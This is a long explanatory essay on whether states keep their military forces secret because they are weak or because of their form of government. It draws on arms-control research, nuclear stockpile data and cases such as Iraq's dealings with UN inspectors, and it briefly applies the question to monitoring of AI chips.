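# Do states resist military transparency because of their form of government or because they are weak?

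## Two explanations for military secrecy and how to tell them apart

Governments differ widely in how much they reveal to other states about their armed forces, most plainly about nuclear weapons. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States, Britain and France have ever declared the size of their stockpiles, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). China has had the bomb since 1964 and has never given a number. Britain stopped publishing its figures in 2021 and France followed in March 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Both are still democracies, although the contrast with China had long looked like one between open democracies and a closed one-party state.

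One explanation for such secrecy is weakness. A government that shows a stronger rival how few weapons it has, or where it keeps them, helps the rival plan an attack and judge how much it can demand. A rival that has to guess may overestimate the government's strength. A strong state loses little by being open and may frighten others by showing what it has. *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency* (Kardon 2010) describes how Chinese officials long used this argument to turn down Western requests for more information.

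The other explanation is the form of government. Authoritarian rulers hold power partly by controlling what people know, and they often rely on the army to protect them from coups and uprisings, so they have domestic reasons for military secrecy. They also face less pressure to disclose. Oliker, Stärk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Truth or Dare* that democracies often owe their citizens some account of their forces, strategy and military budget.

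Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants a secretive state to become more transparent. A government that hides military information because it is weak may become more open as it arms, or may accept inspections that protect its military secrets, but a government that relies on secrecy to stay in power has no such reason to open up. The same question applies to proposals for compute monitoring, which would let outsiders check how many specialised AI chips a state or company has, where they are, or what their owners do with them.

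### Declaring, watching and inspecting

Transparency means letting other states learn about one's forces or programmes by declaring them, tolerating observation or admitting inspectors. *Assessing Chinese Military Transparency* (Kiselycznyk and Saunders 2010) uses a narrower definition that covers only the information a government provides. Opacity is a deliberate policy of keeping other states uncertain about the size, location or quality of one's forces, so a government that fails to report its forces only because it is too disorganised to count them is not opaque in this sense.

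Verification is checking whether a state keeps an agreed limit. One method is on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit facilities inside the state. Another is unilateral monitoring, which means watching a state without its help, using satellites, sensors or spies. Treaties use the term "national technical means" for the lawful part of this monitoring. Which method is enough depends largely on what is being limited. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build and were built in the open. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles did need inspectors, because those missiles sat on mobile launchers that could move at night and escape the satellites.

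A state reveals less by publishing a figure than by admitting an inspector. The government chooses what to publish, so it can give a round number or a ceiling and leave out locations, and outsiders usually cannot confirm the figure. An inspector also sees whatever is near the item being inspected. Monitoring good enough to prove that a state is complying may therefore reveal secrets that would help the monitoring side in a war, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off.

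So a state may accept one concession and refuse the other. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until February 2026, Russia agreed to allow inspections and exchange detailed data with Washington. But Oliker and colleagues report that it has never told the public how many shorter-range nuclear warheads it has. Even a strong democracy may object to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman found that after the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities in the early 1980s, its own policymakers decided they could not accept such inspections at home.

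### What counts as weak, and what counts as authoritarian

The simplest way to measure a state's weakness is to count its weapons. The estimates below are from SIPRI (2026) and cover warheads available for use, not those awaiting dismantling.

| State | Estimated warheads, January 2026 | Has the government ever declared a total? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | No |
| United States | 3,700 | Yes, with gaps in recent years |
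| China | 620 | No |
| France | 290 | Yes, until 2026 |
| Britain | 225 | Yes, until 2021 |
| India | 190 | No |
| Pakistan | 170 | No |
| Israel | 90 | No, and it does not acknowledge having any |
| North Korea | 60 | No |

Warhead counts can be a misleading measure of weakness, though, because a nuclear state most fears losing its weapons before it can use them. It is less vulnerable if it has a second-strike force, one able to survive an attack and retaliate. A Belfer Center discussion of China's older arsenal cites outside estimates of about 400 warheads but only about 20 missiles able to reach the United States, and those missiles might have taken up to three hours to fuel. An attacker who knew their exact number and locations might have hoped to destroy them all. Britain has fewer warheads than China had then, but it keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, under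 the policy in the UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021*. Knowing the size of the British stockpile would not help a rival find that submarine.

A state can also be weak in conventional (non-nuclear) forces. Britain was a great naval power in 1932, but its Admiralty opposed international inspection because stocks of war material had in some respects run dangerously low and the country was safe only while others did not know this. Coe and Vaynman draw this account from Cabinet papers. Weakness also depends on which states are being compared. China in 2010 was far weaker than the United States but already had the largest defence budget in the Asia-Pacific region, so Kiselycznyk and Saunders thought the argument from weakness was becoming less convincing.

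Researchers mostly use expert ratings to measure regime type. The best-known come from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit. According to the Pew Research Center, V-Dem asks scholars and country experts about elections, checks and balances and civil rights, while the other two cover similar topics but weight them somewhat differently. V-Dem also classifies countries as closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies or liberal democracies. Democracy Without Borders notes that countries near the boundary between two classes are hard to place.

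These ratings risk making the argument circular because they partly reflect civil liberties, including how freely information moves. If a country is rated authoritarian partly because its government censors the press, it is unsurprising that the same government says little about its missiles. The regime explanation has to be the stronger claim that the way rulers hold power changes what they will show foreigners, even when the military risk is the same.

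### Why the evidence is tangled

Most of the secretive nuclear states are both authoritarian and weaker than the United States, so their secrecy fits either explanation. A rough tally of the nine nuclear states slightly favours the regime explanation. Of the five with long records of elected civilian government (the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel), three have at some time declared a warhead total. None of the other four has. The pattern is weaker for strength, measured by arsenal size. One of the two states with the largest arsenals has declared a total, and so have two of the other seven.

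Nine cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. Another problem is that the three governments that declared their totals are also military allies. Britain and France could publish small numbers knowing that the United States, the strongest military power in the world, was on their side, whereas China had the United States as its main rival.

Comparing more countries does not necessarily help tell the two explanations apart. Kiselycznyk and Saunders scored China's 2008 defence white paper (a government's public statement of its defence policy) and those of 13 other Asia-Pacific governments in 19 categories. China scored about the same as India and most of Southeast Asia, and well below Japan and South Korea. But the East Asian and Pacific countries in the sample were generally richer, stronger and more democratic than the Southeast Asian ones, so any of these three differences could explain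 why most of them were more open.

Governments' statements about their motives are also weak evidence. Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, told a Russian newspaper that China needed "a certain degree of ambiguity" about its numbers, given American hostility and an American arsenal of 6,000 warheads, according to the South China Morning Post. The UK government defended its own turn to secrecy by saying that ambiguity complicates the calculations of potential aggressors. These two very different governments gave nearly the same reason, and it may be real. But any government would give it, since no ruling party announces that it hides the military budget for fear of its own generals. Public statements will therefore tend to support the weakness explanation whether or not it is true.

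The same caution applies to more careful work on published texts. The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro examined over 100 authoritative Chinese sources and found strategic thinking consistent with what she calls the vulnerability hypothesis, that rising powers reject transparency because it exposes them to a stronger rival. These sources are much better evidence than a single interview, but their writers would be unlikely to name the safety of the leadership as a motive, even if it were one. Papers and recordings that officials never meant to publish are better evidence, but access to them is uneven. Coe and Vaynman could quote British Cabinet memoranda at length but found internal Soviet discussions harder to get.

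Both explanations may be true of the same state. Where the government controls the press and the army runs the factories, an inspector can discover more secrets than in a country where newspapers have already published most of them. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the same inspection is riskier for a closed state. If so, a weak, closed state has more reason to refuse inspection than an equally weak but open one, and the useful question is how much each cause contributes.

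### Four tests

Four comparisons can help to pull the explanations apart, though none does it cleanly.

The most direct test is to follow one regime as it grows stronger. If weakness causes its secrecy, it should disclose more as its forces improve, but if the form of government is the cause, the secrecy should last. Kardon predicted more disclosure in 2010, writing that by China's own logic better forces were likely to bring more transparency. Deciding when a state has stopped being weak is hard, however. SIPRI calculates that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has now, so a defender of the weakness explanation can keep answering "not yet". That answer has some merit, because a half-finished build-up may be the worst time to reveal one's forces. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, observed in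 2014 that weak but improving forces could provoke stronger states to act. The test therefore needs a threshold fixed in advance. A secure second-strike force is a better threshold than equal numbers, since a state that has one no longer needs to fear that publishing its total will invite a disarming attack. China showed 52 new weapons systems at its 2009 parade, but parades do not count as greater transparency, because a weak state has every reason to display its best weapons and keep quiet about the rest.

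One can also compare different regimes of similar strength. The weakness explanation implies that they should be about equally secretive, while the regime explanation implies that the democracy should disclose more. Among nuclear states, Britain and France are the natural comparisons for China when its arsenal was small, though the problem of alliances mentioned earlier applies. India and Pakistan are another pair with arsenals of similar size. India has had elected governments for nearly all its history, while Pakistan's army has ruled for long stretches, yet according to SIPRI both publish very little about their nuclear programmes. That counts against the regime explanation, but the white papers support it. Kiselycznyk and Saunders found that the two Southeast Asian governments that were generally more open than their neighbours were Indonesia and the Philippines, both democracies. Regime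 type may matter more for routine defence documents than for nuclear forces, where a mistake could be fatal.

If a regime changes while the state's strength stays roughly the same, secrecy should change if the form of government causes it and persist if weakness does. Clean examples are rare because revolutions and collapses usually wreck armies too. The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev comes fairly close, although the Communist Party still ruled. It dropped its long opposition to on-site inspection in the mid-1980s, and no change in its military strength explains the decision. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to the leaders' new judgement that the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and that inspections would do little harm to Soviet military power.

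The United States may now be another example. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest drop V-Dem reported for any country, while its usable stockpile held steady at about 3,700 warheads. Greater American secrecy in the next few years would fit the regime explanation, but it would not prove much alone. The first Trump administration withheld the stockpile figure in 2019 and 2020, and the Biden administration released it in 2021, a reversal that had little to do with the country's strength or its form of government.

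The remaining test is to look at what a government hides and from whom. A state that hides out of weakness should guard whatever a foreign attacker could use, such as the number and positions of its missiles and the gaps in its supplies. It has no special reason to hide these things from its own citizens once foreigners know them. A regime that hides to protect itself should also guard matters of little use to a foreign army, such as corruption, quarrels among commanders or the details of the budget, and should keep even what foreign governments have already published from its own public. Some secrets, such as the locations of missile submarines, don't help distinguish the two explanations, because every state with such submarines hides where they are.

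Iraq in the 1990s shows how much this test can reveal and where it fails. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors, and American officials took this to mean that it had weapons to hide, but it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the obstruction took place at presidential palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which handled Saddam's personal protection. The aim looks like regime security, a government's safety from its enemies at home. But the United States was backing coup plots at the time, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. The secrets that protected Saddam from Iraqi plotters also protected him from a much stronger foreign state, so we cannot tell from the kind of secret which fear came first.

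## Why a weaker state may gain from secrecy

A weaker state can have four military reasons for secrecy. Secrecy may help its weapons survive an attack, lead a rival to overestimate its strength, hide gaps that a rival could exploit, or give it time to catch up. Governments would hide different things and open up at different times depending on the reason, so weakness alone does not explain much about a state's secrecy.

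### Targets, doubt, gaps and time

A small force survives a surprise attack only if the attacker cannot find all of it. Suppose a state has 20 missiles spread among 100 identical shelters, and its rival has 40 warheads to spare, each certain to destroy one shelter. A rival that knows which shelters hold missiles can destroy all 20, but one that has to guess will destroy 8 on average, leaving 12 to strike back. The state could announce that it has 20 missiles without changing this result. The need to hide targets therefore explains secrecy about locations better than secrecy about totals, except perhaps when a force is so small that revealing its size would encourage a rival to try to find and destroy every missile.

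Missile submarines hide in the ocean instead of in shelters, though they may be easier to find than their owners think. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, according to Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017). After a spy ring told Moscow, the Americans needed years to recover even part of that ability.

A state with few or no advanced weapons may also be safer if its rival thinks it has more. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big power that suspects a small one of having acquired such weapons. The small power can admit or refuse inspectors, who cost almost nothing and never make mistakes. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never wants to attack; a hawk, who attacks whether or not the small power is armed; or an opportunist, who wants to attack only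 if the small power is unarmed.

Doubt can restrain the opportunist. Suppose, for illustration, that this leader gains 5 from an attack but also loses 10 if the small power turns out to be armed, and loses 2 by leaving an armed small power alone. If the leader thinks the small power is armed with probability p, attacking yields 5 − 10p on average and holding back yields −2p. The opportunist therefore holds back when p is above 5/8. Even a small power with no advanced weapons is then safe from this leader, as long as it keeps inspectors out and p stays that high.

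Doubt of this kind works only if armed states refuse inspection too. If every armed state showed its weapons, refusing inspection would reveal that a state had none. In the model, armed states refuse because a big power that saw the weapons might conclude that their owner was likely to share them with terrorists, and therefore attack. A North Korean vice foreign minister expressed a similar worry to visiting American scientists, saying the United States might act against the North if they reported at home that it had nuclear weapons.

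Ambiguity can even suit the big power. When inspections reveal everything, being unarmed invites attack, so the small power in the model always tries to arm. When it can rely on doubt, it may save the money. How much this helps the big power depends on the cost of arming:

- If weapons are so expensive that the small power would not seek them even under inspection, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity.
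- If weapons are cheap, the small power will probably seek them anyway, and an opportunist would rather know whether it has succeeded.
- Between these extremes, every type of leader in the big power is better off with ambiguity.

The small power can lose from ambiguity, because some opportunists will gamble on attacking it when seeing its weapons would have deterred them. The historical evidence for such bluffing is also weaker than the theory. Baliga and Sjöström's leading example is Saddam Hussein's Iraq, but Coe and Vaynman report that Koblentz found no evidence that Iraq kept up doubts about its weapons to deter Iran.

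States may have reason to hide their strength even if they are not weak. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) analyses models in which two states begin with no secrets from each other, invest in their forces and then bargain, and fight if the bargaining fails. Each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war. For example, if a rival assumed that a state had armed heavily, the state could save its money and still win concessions, so a rival that understood this would stop making that assumption. Because the result applies to both states, it helps to explain why military secrecy is common, but not why the weaker side would be more secretive.

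A rival that learns of gaps in a state's defences, such as Britain's depleted stocks in 1932, can plan to exploit them. American officials of the same era also thought inspections would do them more harm than good, partly because the Japanese might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, observes that soldiers and leaders have long had easy ways to prove what their forces can do, so a lack of means does not explain their silence. Lindsey argues that they stay silent because an opponent who learns about a state's forces can change its own strategy, and with it the odds of victory. A state therefore has reason to hide its strengths as well as its gaps.

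Finally, a state may want to keep a military build-up secret until it is finished, since a half-finished one can provoke an attack. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, considers a country with two enemies, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and another inclined to strike first if the country is growing strong. Such a country may do best by revealing nothing, depending on how aggressive its enemies are and how good their intelligence is. This reason for secrecy should no longer apply once the weapons are ready. Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state wants its rival to know, because it can then bargain for better terms.

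### How the trade-off prevents agreement

Coe and Vaynman's model shows how dangers like these can block an arms agreement that would benefit both sides. Two states have a dispute. One of them, the arming state, can try to acquire a new weapon, and the other, the monitoring state, would like to stop it. Each round has four steps:

1. The monitoring state offers a settlement or takes costly action, such as an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
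2. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in the weapon. An investment costs money and may fail.
4. The monitoring state may detect the investment. If the arming state is closed, the monitor has only its own spies and satellites. If the arming state is open, the chance of detection is higher.

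Without an agreement, the arming state stays closed and invests in arms, and the monitoring state tolerates this, goes to war, or arms itself too. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman stress that the arming state stays closed to avoid giving its rival an advantage in a conflict, not to conceal its arming, which both sides expect anyway.

An agreement would spare both sides these costs. The arming state would promise not to arm, and the monitoring state would reward it with a better settlement. For the promise to be believable, the chance of detection must be high enough to make cheating unprofitable, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If one ignores the discounting of future gains, the condition is:

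[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt. S is the value the agreement saves the two sides in total. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of an attempt. The left side is the largest reward the monitoring state would be willing to offer, multiplied by the chance that a cheating state loses it. A cheating state loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, because the new weapon becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

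Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 100 and k is 1.8. Cheating then has an expected profit of 8.2. The expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10, which reaches 8.2 when τ is 0.8, so the monitor needs at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If its spies and satellites are that good, the two states can make an agreement while the arming state stays closed. Otherwise, the arming state has to open up for an agreement to be possible.

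Opening up may show the monitoring state where to strike, whom to recruit as a spy or which forces are in poor condition. For an agreement to hold, the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than comply. This limits how much access the monitored state can allow, and therefore the chance of detecting cheating. If deterring cheating requires more access than this limit allows, no agreement is possible, because any access that would satisfy the monitoring state would also tempt it to attack or start arming.

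Suppose two states, X and Y, are each negotiating an agreement that needs detection of 0.8. X can safely allow 0.9, so it can accept any arrangement between 0.8 and 0.9. Y can safely allow only 0.4, so it has to refuse, even if it does not intend to cheat and would be better off with the agreement. Now suppose engineers design a shielded measurement, which shows whether an item is of the banned type and hides everything else about it. American negotiators devised a sensor of this kind for the 1987 missile treaty. If the device raises Y's ceiling to 0.85, an agreement becomes possible even though Y is no stronger or more trusting than before.

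We cannot tell from the model why Y's ceiling was so low. Y may have a small arsenal that inspectors would help a rival locate, or it may fear for its leader's safety at home, as Iraq seems to have done in the 1990s. Coe and Vaynman count both as harms to security, so a refusal that fits their model may support either the weakness or the regime explanation.

The ceiling also depends on what the agreement covers. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible, with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production is slow, hard to disguise and limited to a few large plants. Work on the bomb needs little space and can pass for ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit many military bases. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran followed this division. It provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge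 plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives and which the United States might one day have wanted to bomb.

In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement if monitoring revealed nothing useful in a war, however tempting the weapon. The evidence for this strong result is narrower than it may look. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War superpowers. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the cases contain only a handful of negotiations. Coe and Vaynman also judge how severe the trade-off was from what policymakers believed at the time, and an official who disliked a treaty for other reasons could always object that inspectors would spy.

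### Strong states with secrets, weak states without them

The arming state in the model need not be the weaker one. Coe and Vaynman find that their main results still hold when both states can arm and both can be monitored. A strong state may even have more secrets worth stealing. In 1951, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, the CIA studied proposals for disarmament. Its analysts recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, although they saw no way to be sure of Soviet compliance without inspections.

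A state may also hide its strength. In Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010), a state that may be strong or weak makes a demand, and its rival accepts it or fights. A rival that chooses to fight can first pay to mobilise more forces, which is worthwhile only against a strong opponent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strong state would beat an unprepared rival 70 per cent of the time and a prepared one 40 per cent of the time, while a weak state would win 30 and 25 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the rival will prepare only if doing so lowers its opponent's chance of winning by more than 10 points. It will then prepare if it thinks the chance that its opponent is strong is above 20 per cent. A strong state that reveals its strength therefore lowers its own chance of winning a war from 70 to 40 per cent. Slantchev shows that it will sometimes make the modest demand of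 a weak state instead, accepting a worse bargain if the rival agrees so that the rival may be unprepared if it fights.

Slantchev uses the model to explain China's conduct in Korea in 1950. China wanted to keep American-led forces from taking over the North. A visible deployment might have deterred them, but China moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea in secret, with orders to freeze if an aircraft appeared by day. The American-led command, which had over 440,000 troops, estimated that it faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese and went on the offensive. China hid its strength on the ground because it was weak in the air, and enemy aircraft could have destroyed its columns on the march. A single ranking of the two countries by strength would not have predicted this.

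A strong state may show or hide a capability depending on how easily others could counter it. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long argue that states are more likely to show a secret capability if they could duplicate it and if the adversary may struggle to respond. Their earlier essay describes CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command. The Soviets could have fixed the flaws it exploited fairly easily, so Washington had good reason to keep it secret. With stealth aircraft, the United States apparently let Moscow learn that the technology worked but fed it false details about how. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise recommends showing what a weapon can do and concealing the technical data. A strong state can therefore look open by putting on impressive displays while still refusing inspectors who might find out how its weapons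 work.

Weak states sometimes gain from transparency. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept international inspection of their nuclear facilities. Almost every such state has joined, and most of them are militarily weak. If weakness alone made governments refuse inspectors, the treaty would have few members.

Part of the answer is that most of these states have few military secrets at their nuclear facilities. Their rivals' aims also matter. Proof that a state is unarmed encourages an opportunist who wants to take something from it, but reassures a leader who objects only to its having weapons. Baliga and Sjöström briefly consider the second kind of leader, whom they call a "tough dove" and who is willing to attack a small power only if it is armed. An unarmed state that faces only tough doves should welcome inspectors.

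### When civilian and military technology look alike

The trade-off also depends on the technology, regardless of which state owns it. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. They classify technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one (distinguishability) and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration). A battleship does not look like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Inspectors need more access to catch a violation when the two versions look alike, and that access also exposes other weapons and commercial secrets when the technology is in use everywhere.

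| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or on limited access |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and recent space technology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of this table the "dead zone". State X from the earlier example shows how a technology can end up there. X could safely allow detection of 0.9 when inspectors had to visit a few military plants. If they must search hundreds of ordinary factories for the same level of detection, they will learn far more about X, and the most it can safely allow may fall to 0.7. X could then not safely accept an agreement that requires 0.8, even though its strength and government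 have not changed.

Vaynman and Volpe used case studies to code 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Only two fall in the easiest category: long-range rockets since 1970 and early space technology. The superpowers also had other reasons to limit their rockets, including the fright of the Cuban missile crisis and the rough equality of their forces. The evidence for the dead zone covers more technologies, but the study leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it offers no direct evidence about AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of the technologies they excluded would belong in the dead zone and that no agreements limit them. They did not count this in favour of their theory, because states may have had little reason to want such limits.

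### What the weakness explanation has to add

Predicting what a weak state will do requires knowing which secret it is protecting, because the four reasons for secrecy imply different behaviour.

| Reason for secrecy | What the state should hide most carefully | When it should become more open |
|---|---|---|
| To protect weapons from attack | Locations and movements | When enough weapons would survive even if rivals knew the total |
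| To seem stronger than it is | Totals and quality | When its real strength matches what rivals believe |
| To cover gaps | Stocks, readiness and defences | When it has filled the gaps |
| To buy time | The pace and aim of the build-up | When the build-up is complete |

If a government with a secure second-strike force still refuses to publish a total, a defender of the weakness explanation has to show that the government has one of the other reasons for secrecy. Switching to another reason whenever a prediction fails would make the explanation impossible to refute.

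The prediction must also account for the rival's aims and what a proposal would reveal. Admitting inspectors may help a weak state if its rival fears its weapons, but hurt it if the rival wants its territory. A weak state may also accept monitoring of a reactor but refuse it at an air base.

States also differ in how well they can keep secrets. Slantchev argues that open political debate makes it hard for democratic leaders to hide whether they are willing to fight. If the same is true of military preparations, a democracy and an equally weak autocracy could have the same motive for secrecy, yet the world would know more about the democracy. Counting disclosures would then overstate the democracy's willingness to be transparent.

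Offering a state shielded measurement is a better test of why it resists inspection. If it refuses ordinary inspection only because that would expose military weaknesses, it should accept a method that conceals them, provided that it trusts the equipment and wants the agreement. If it still refuses under those conditions, military weakness is probably not the main reason.

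## Why the form of government may matter

A government that refuses even a measurement shielded to protect its military secrets may have reasons besides protecting those secrets. Perhaps nobody at home can make it disclose anything, or so little about the country is public that inspectors would learn too much. Its rulers may also fear what their own people would find out, and its armed forces may keep secrets out of habit.

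### Who can make a government disclose

Gathering and publishing information costs money and makes corruption harder to hide, so leaders have little reason to do it unless withholding information could get them into trouble with voters, legislators, courts or journalists. The best-known research on this concerns economic data. In *Measuring Transparency*, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2014) built an index from the figures that 125 countries reported to the World Bank between 1980 and 2010. *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability* (2015), by the same three political scientists, found that autocracies that disclosed more had more strikes and protests, and were more likely to fall to mass unrest or become democracies. The paper's explanation is that people are more willing to strike or protest if they expect others to join them, and bad economic figures show everyone at once that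 others have cause to be angry.

However, the three say in Princeton SPIA's *Q&A* about their later book that disclosure also made coups against autocrats less likely, so a ruler has to weigh the risk of protest against the risk of a coup. It is also unclear how far these results apply to weapons. A potential protester would learn very little from a warhead total about whether other citizens are angry, but might learn more from a military budget.

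In democracies, the pressure to disclose is weaker on military matters than on economic ones. Michael Colaresi's *Democracy Declassified* describes a "secrecy dilemma" in which secrecy is useful against foreign rivals, but citizens cannot tell whether officials are using it to hide corruption or incompetence. Colaresi links officials' discretion over what to hide to the Watergate scandal and to domestic spying in France, Norway and Canada. He proposes oversight by institutions that can deter such abuse without revealing the secrets. Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014) quotes his finding that democracies with strong oversight win more of their crises against non-democracies than democracies that leave secrecy to the executive do.

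But a democracy can answer to its parliament and still tell other states very little, because legislators who read secret files do not pass them on to foreign rivals. Legislators may not even ask to see the files. Hernes, who once headed the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, writes that politicians and citizens in all democracies commonly prefer not to know about covert operations.

A democracy can hide a great deal, as the United States does. US spending on classifying and protecting information rose from $8.65 billion in 2007 to $18.39 billion in 2017, according to the National Intelligence University (2023). Some of the increase may have paid for better protection of the same secrets, but much of the secrecy seems unnecessary. In testimony, the National Security Archive, a private group that collects declassified documents, cited an estimate that only 10 per cent of classification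 legitimately protected secrets. So officials in democracies also keep secrets out of habit.

American law lets outsiders obtain government documents, though slowly. In 2006 the Archive asked the CIA for its internal review of how it had misjudged Iraq's weapons. It received a copy six years later, with much of the text blacked out, according to Time. A democracy can thus keep a secret for years, but it is more likely than a closed state to have procedures that eventually reveal it.

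### What an open society has already given away

Regime type may also matter even if no one forces the government to speak. Coe and Vaynman compare two countries to show why the same inspection is riskier for a closed state. In the first, a free press reports on the economy, politics and the armed forces, and the inspectors visit sites run by civilian firms with no role in defence or policing. In the second, the government controls the press, and the army runs the sites and helps keep the rulers in power. Inspectors there could learn about other weapons, the state of the economy, corruption among officials or quarrels among officers.

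On this account, authoritarian rulers refuse inspection more often than elected ones because it does them more harm, even if they value secrecy no more. They also have to accept more of it to satisfy a rival. Suppose an agreement requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting cheating, and a rival using only newspapers, satellites and spies would have a 60 per cent chance in an open country and a 30 per cent chance in a closed one. Inspectors would then have to add 20 percentage points in the open country and 50 in the closed one, where each visit would also reveal more.

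This may partly explain why the United States wanted inspections during the Cold War and the Soviet Union resisted them. American officials believed their country's openness put it at a disadvantage because the Soviet Union could already learn so much about it. Their support for inspections therefore reflected American interests as well as any democratic principle. Coe and Vaynman infer that hostile states should find arms agreements easier to reach if both are open, but they leave this prediction for others to test.

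Inspection also harms a state more when its rival is stronger, since a stronger rival can do more with what it learns. Suppose an inspection would expose 10 new secrets in an open state and 40 in a closed one. Suppose also that each exposed secret does the state 1 unit of harm if its rival is about as strong as it is, and 3 units if the rival is much stronger.

| | Rival of similar strength | Much stronger rival |
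|---|---|---|
| **Open state** | 10 | 30 |
| **Closed state** | 40 | 120 |

Weakness adds 20 units to the harm from inspections for the open state and 80 for the closed one. If the two causes multiply each other like this, weakness accounts for no fixed share of a weak, closed state's reluctance. Such a state could become much more willing to admit inspectors by arming, which would cut the harm from 120 to 40, or by opening up, which would cut it to 30.

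Inspecting civilian-owned sites can still expose secrets, because firms have their own. The United States turned against its own "anytime anywhere" proposal partly because Soviet inspectors might spy on industrial processes, stealth technology and radar. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections. An elected government may therefore refuse inspectors to protect its industry, but the factories in this case made weapons, so it is weak evidence that commercial worries alone would be enough. The case does suggest comparing sites as well as countries, because a democracy whose most valuable technology is inside the inspected factory may have more to lose than an autocracy whose inspected factory is ordinary.

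### Rulers, generals and subordinates

Leaders keep some military secrets because of who would learn them at home. Inspectors' findings can reach the public or a ruler's rivals, and evidence that a prized weapon does not work may harm a leader more at home than abroad. Armed forces that answer to no parliament, auditor or newspaper have a similar motive for secrecy, since they can hide waste by calling it a military secret.

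Rulers and generals may have different interests, however, as they did when Gorbachev's government accepted inspections that its generals had resisted. Secrecy that comes from military habit may therefore end quickly if the leader wants it to and subordinates carry out the order.

### Iraq's weapons inspectors, 1991–2003

Researchers can examine these motives more closely in Iraq's case, because in 2003 American-led forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's private meetings. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned it from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or longer-range missiles. The Council made relief from economic sanctions depend on disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), sent inspectors. Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid others. In July 1991 Saddam ordered the secret destruction of large numbers of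 undeclared weapons, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's programmes after the 2003 invasion. Iraq kept no adequate record of the destruction, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone.

In August 1995, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The regime expected him to reveal everything, so it moved boxes of hidden documents to his chicken farm and led UN officials to them. It was really trying to disclose what it had hidden while blaming Kamil, but the episode convinced UNSCOM that the highest levels of the regime had directed the deception. The inspectors therefore shifted their attention to the organisations closest to Saddam.

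Iraq's Special Security Office protected Saddam and watched over the loyalty of elite army units, and in the early 1990s it had helped to hide weapons and documents. Inspectors could hardly investigate how it had hidden weapons without learning how it protected Saddam. The palaces posed the same problem, because they were large enough to hide weapons work but Saddam also lived in them. Before inspections of its sites, the office's staff had orders to hide Saddam's instructions, anything about his family, staff lists, financial data and war plans. Of these, only the war plans would be an obvious secret to keep from a foreign army.

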